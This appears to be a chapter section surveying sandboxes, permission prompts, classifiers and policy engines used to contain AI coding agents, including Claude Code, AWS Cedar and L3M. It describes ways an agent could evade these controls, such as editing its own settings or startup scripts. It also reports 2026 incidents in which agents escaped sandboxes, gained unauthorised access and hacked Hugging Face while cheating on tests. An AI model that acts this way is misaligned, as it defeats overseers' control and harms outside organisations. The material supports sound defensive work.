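Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticOS*, object that ordinary system calls that are harmless one at a time combine into behaviour far beyond the user's task. They propose an operating system in which agents can't start arbitrary programs or open raw connections. An agent would declare its task in advance and get only a few specific operations, such as fetching data from a named site. This would restore a list of named tools at a lower level, but remove much of the reason for giving an agent a shell.

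### The layers around Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, combines several of these checks. The first two in the table apply before a command runs, and the other two while it runs.

| Layer | Basis for the decision | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Permission rules and prompts | the tool and the text of the command | what the command's program does |
| Automatic approval | a model's judgement of the user's messages and the agent's calls | the model can be wrong |
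| File limits | the files that a running command tries to open | most files are readable by default |
| Network proxy | the name of the site that a command tries to reach | the contents of encrypted traffic |

Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* explains the lower two layers, which users can turn on for the Bash shell. The operating system applies the file limits to every program that a command starts, so they hold even when an allowed command does more than its name suggests. By default, a command can write only in the project's folder but can read almost the whole computer, including the files where developers usually keep login keys, unless the user blocks those files. The proxy runs outside the sandbox, and the user has to approve each new site.

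File limits and network limits depend on each other. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* points out that an agent with unrestricted network access could send out the user's keys, and that an agent that could change any file could easily escape the sandbox and regain network access. Approving a site can also allow more than the user expects. Anthropic warns that data can leak through a broad domain such as `github.com` if it is allowed.

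The sandbox doesn't provide complete mediation, because it covers only shell commands. The agent's file tools and any MCP servers run directly on the user's computer unless the user runs all of Claude Code inside a container or a virtual machine. Some programs don't work in the sandbox, so users can list exceptions that run outside it. When the sandbox causes a command to fail, Claude may also propose rerunning it outside the sandbox, which requires approval.

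If the sandbox can't start, for example because a required package is missing, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without it. This is hard to reconcile with the principle of fail-safe defaults. It is convenient for someone trying out the product, but a user who overlooks the warning may not realise that commands are running outside a sandbox. An organisation can configure Claude Code to refuse to start instead.

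### How often people approve

Before automatic approval, Claude Code normally asked users to confirm each command or file change. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a rise to 97%.

Most of the commands were probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Users did reject 39% of the plans Claude presented, though a plan gives them more to disagree with than a single command does.

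A controlled study gives better evidence. Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Security people call this decline *approval fatigue*.

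The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was about to make automatic approval the default. Still, people would have to be several times more careful with their own projects than the testers were for an approval prompt to be a reliable check.

Many users also stop the prompts from appearing. Almost half of command-line Claude Code users had written a rule allowing some shell commands in advance, and many of these rules covered a whole programming language. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks.

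Automatic approval, which Anthropic calls *auto mode*, became the default for new sessions on most individual and small-team plans in August 2026. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow. For Claude Code, it works roughly like this:

1. Tools that only read run at once, as do calls that the user's narrower rules allow. Auto mode ignores broad rules such as "any Python command".
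2. The agent may edit files inside the project without a check, because the user can review those changes later.
3. Other calls go to a *classifier*, a model that decides whether to block them. It first gives a quick answer that leans towards blocking, and reasons at length only about the calls it has flagged.
4. After a refusal, the agent can look for a safer method. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

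The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's calls, but not the agent's explanations or the text its tools return. It is therefore much better protected than the judge that Li and colleagues tested, whose prompt could include part of an attacker's email. However, it can't determine where a value came from. Because the owner named neither account in her request, the classifier would have no more basis for refusing a payment to the thief than for refusing one to Harlow.

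In the first published tests, the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls by Anthropic's employees. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it.

The later study gave the classifier the same dangerous commands as the human testers, and the classifier blocked 89% of them. In a separate test by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 planted attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in auto mode. That result is weak evidence that the classifier works, because attacks on those models succeeded only 0.09% of the time without it.

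Auto mode is probably safer than a tired person clicking "yes", but it adds a model to the trusted computing base. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### Keeping the agent away from its own settings

All these layers get their rules from files on a computer where the agent can write files. If the agent could change those rules, it could remove a restriction with one command and do the forbidden thing with the next, so the operating system could enforce every rule correctly and still provide no protection.

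The sandbox in Claude Code blocks shell commands from writing to Claude Code's settings files, including those an organisation has set centrally. In auto mode, a classifier also has a rule against changes to the agent's permissions. The sandbox's block is the stronger protection because the operating system enforces it without having to identify a command's purpose.

Even if the settings file is protected, an agent can get around the sandbox if it can write a program that somebody else will run. For example, a planted instruction might lead it to alter a script that starts whenever the owner opens a new terminal window. The script would then run outside the sandbox with her authority. The default file limits block changes to such scripts, but a user who allows writing to more folders may remove this protection without realising it.

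A company may also want to stop its own developers from loosening the rules. It can force the sandbox on and restrict network access to approved sites. But Claude Code combines the company's list of commands that run outside the sandbox with the developer's own, so a developer can always exempt more commands, even though the agent can't.

### Amazon's Cedar in Bedrock AgentCore

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a monitor that runs outside the agent. The monitor is the policy engine in AgentCore, AWS's service for running agents, and AWS announced its general release in March 2026 (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). The engine is attached to a *gateway* between the agent and its remote tools, and it evaluates rules written in Cedar, a policy language that AWS developed.

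A Cedar policy for the invoice might look like this:

```
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"MakePayment",
  resource
)
when {
  context.input.account == "...4417" &&
  context.input.amount <= 480
};
```

When the agent calls a tool, the gateway gives the engine the user's identity, the tool's name and the arguments. The engine allows the call if at least one "permit" rule matches and no "forbid" rule does. The gateway also hides from the agent any tool that the policy would always refuse. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains that facts about the user come from a signed token that the model can't alter, while the model supplies the arguments. In this policy, the account number is an argument, so the model supplies it.

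*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes how AWS wrote a simplified version of Cedar in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs, and proved seven properties of it. These include that a matching "forbid" rule always overrides "permit" rules, that Cedar refuses a request when no "permit" rule matches, and that the order of the rules does not affect the decision.

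The Lean model has 1,673 lines. AWS's customers run a separate program, written in 15,693 lines of Rust. Nobody has proved that the two agree, so Disselkoen and colleagues test whether they do. Their software generates random policies and requests, typically millions, for up to six hours a day per test, and compares the model's answers with the program's. Work on the proofs exposed four bugs, and the tests found another 21. The parser, which turns a policy's text into a form the engine can use, has no Lean model, so they could only test it.

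This is weaker than seL4's proof, which covers the C code itself, but it lets programmers change the Rust code without redoing a proof each time. That seems a sensible compromise for a program that AWS updates regularly.

Cedar skips any rule that causes an error, such as one that refers to an argument that doesn't exist. A misspelled word in a "forbid" rule could therefore let a forbidden payment through. Cedar's *validator* checks policies for such errors beforehand, and one of the Lean proofs shows that a policy that passes won't cause one, provided the requests have the expected form. AgentCore runs the validator on policies that a model has written.

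AWS also offers an analysis tool that translates policies into logic. The tool can detect a rule that allows everything, a rule that can never apply, or a "permit" rule that a "forbid" rule cancels. It can also check whether a change makes a policy looser. In one of AWS's examples, adding a condition to an exception in a discount policy allows more discounts, even though the extra condition seems to make the policy stricter.

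The proofs don't cover the rest of the system, including the gateway, which has to pass on the right arguments, and the tools, which have to work as described. The gateway also checks only the traffic that goes through it, so an agent with a shell and its own network connection could contact a service directly unless the service or the network blocks connections that bypass the gateway.

The policy itself can also be wrong. An administrator can describe it in English and have a model translate it into Cedar. If the model wrote 4,800 euros where the administrator had asked for 480, the analysis would not detect the error, because the policy would still be consistent.

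### Capabilities for agents that write their own tools

A coding agent can turn a procedure it uses often into a new tool. If the system treats every available tool as permitted, the agent can give itself more authority by writing one. In *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026), the agent may change which tools it can request, but the system checks the agent's capabilities when a tool tries to access a file, a network connection or another resource. A new tool therefore can't read a file that the agent's existing tools were forbidden to read.

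Zhang reported no unauthorised effects and no wrongful refusals, each out of 119, in tests written for the system. These results show the checks work in the cases he chose. He doesn't claim a sandbox as strong as an operating-system kernel, and his trusted computing base includes the operating system and any person who approves a request.

In *L3M*, Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026) go further by having a compiler check the agent's tools. A team at Amazon wrote L3M, a system for running agents, in Lean. Every operation that affects the outside world requires a capability token as an argument. The function that fetches a web page, for example, needs a network token listing the permitted sites. Only one part of L3M can create such a token, and the build rejects any other code that tries.

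The team assumes that a planted instruction has already taken over the model and asks what it could then do:

- It can't write outside its own folders, because L3M's file tools accept only paths inside them.
- It can't widen its own permissions, because the agent can't write to the record that holds them.
- It can start a helper agent, but L3M never gives a new helper more authority than its parent has.
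- It can edit a *Makefile*, a file of build instructions, but a person has to approve the file before L3M runs it. The approval applies to a hash of the exact contents, so any later edit cancels it.

L3M is also designed to reduce approval fatigue. Actions that it can undo, or that a token has already limited, run without a prompt. A second model reviews most other actions, and L3M asks a person only if the agent and the reviewer still disagree after a short exchange. Users would get fewer prompts, but they would not be asked about an action if the reviewer wrongly agreed with the agent.

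The shell remains the difficult case. L3M's ordinary shell has no network connection, and by default each command goes to the reviewer. An agent with a special permission can use an unrestricted shell, but Eisenach and colleagues state that their argument does not cover that shell. Once an agent can run any program on the computer, the types in L3M's own code no longer limit it.

Their theorems cover individual checks, such as the rule about a helper's authority. The team argues that the checks work together as intended but hasn't proved it. It also trusts the Lean compiler, the Linux kernel and several other programs. Like DelegateGuard, L3M can't prevent misuse within an agent's permissions, such as publishing a key that the agent may read.

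### The developers' reports of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had entered other organisations' computers during security tests. These reports show how limits failed on real infrastructure, but not how often such limits fail, because companies rarely announce that a sandbox has contained an agent. The models were also running with reduced safeguards, and many of the tasks required them to break into software.

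The most serious case occurred at OpenAI in July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the models were supposed to have no internet access but gained it, communicated through channels that OpenAI hadn't authorised, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Nobody had planted an instruction. The agents were mostly trying to cheat on test questions that they couldn't solve. Anderson's panel had assumed a malicious user, and here the agents acted much like one without any human directing them.

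The system did not meet the requirement that it always invoke the monitor. The sandboxes depended on a shared internal service that had more network access than they did, so restricting the sandboxes alone did not control everything the agents could make happen. The service was effectively part of the trusted computing base. Agents later gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's research infrastructure, so parts of the system were not tamper-proof either.

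Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs. According to OpenAI, one team had noticed some of the unauthorised activity in late May, but the leaders who handled a related problem in July didn't know how significant it was.

OpenAI responded by delaying some large training runs, isolating its sandboxes more strictly, restricting internet access and monitoring the models' reasoning more closely. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) also lists regular automated security testing. In the report, OpenAI claims that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the behaviour. That may be true, but OpenAI was judging its own product after the event.

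The research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a separate analysis. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says that OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. Their analysis is therefore of little use for understanding the missed warnings in May and June, or what the agents did inside OpenAI's network in the following week.

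Anthropic's incidents had a simpler cause. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes three cases of unauthorised access to a mistake in another organisation's test environment, which left the internet connection open. No network limit was in force, so the models didn't have to defeat one. A proof about a monitor doesn't help if the monitor is off, so someone has to check that it is on before each test.

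In a fourth case, reported by the UK AI Security Institute, testers deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and it took a series of unauthorised actions online. The connection worked as intended, but it gave the model broader access than its task required, which was a failure of least privilege.

Anthropic paused outside security tests of unreleased models and some of its training, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* (2026) reports that the company has since added stronger sandboxes and real-time monitoring. Anthropic also planned new rules for outside testers and moved 150 product engineers mainly to security work, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*.

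Anthropic acknowledged that it hadn't seen signs of behaviour this severe in its pre-release tests. It has since added a security exercise that contains a deliberate configuration mistake and can't be solved within the rules, to test what a model does when the boundary is missing.
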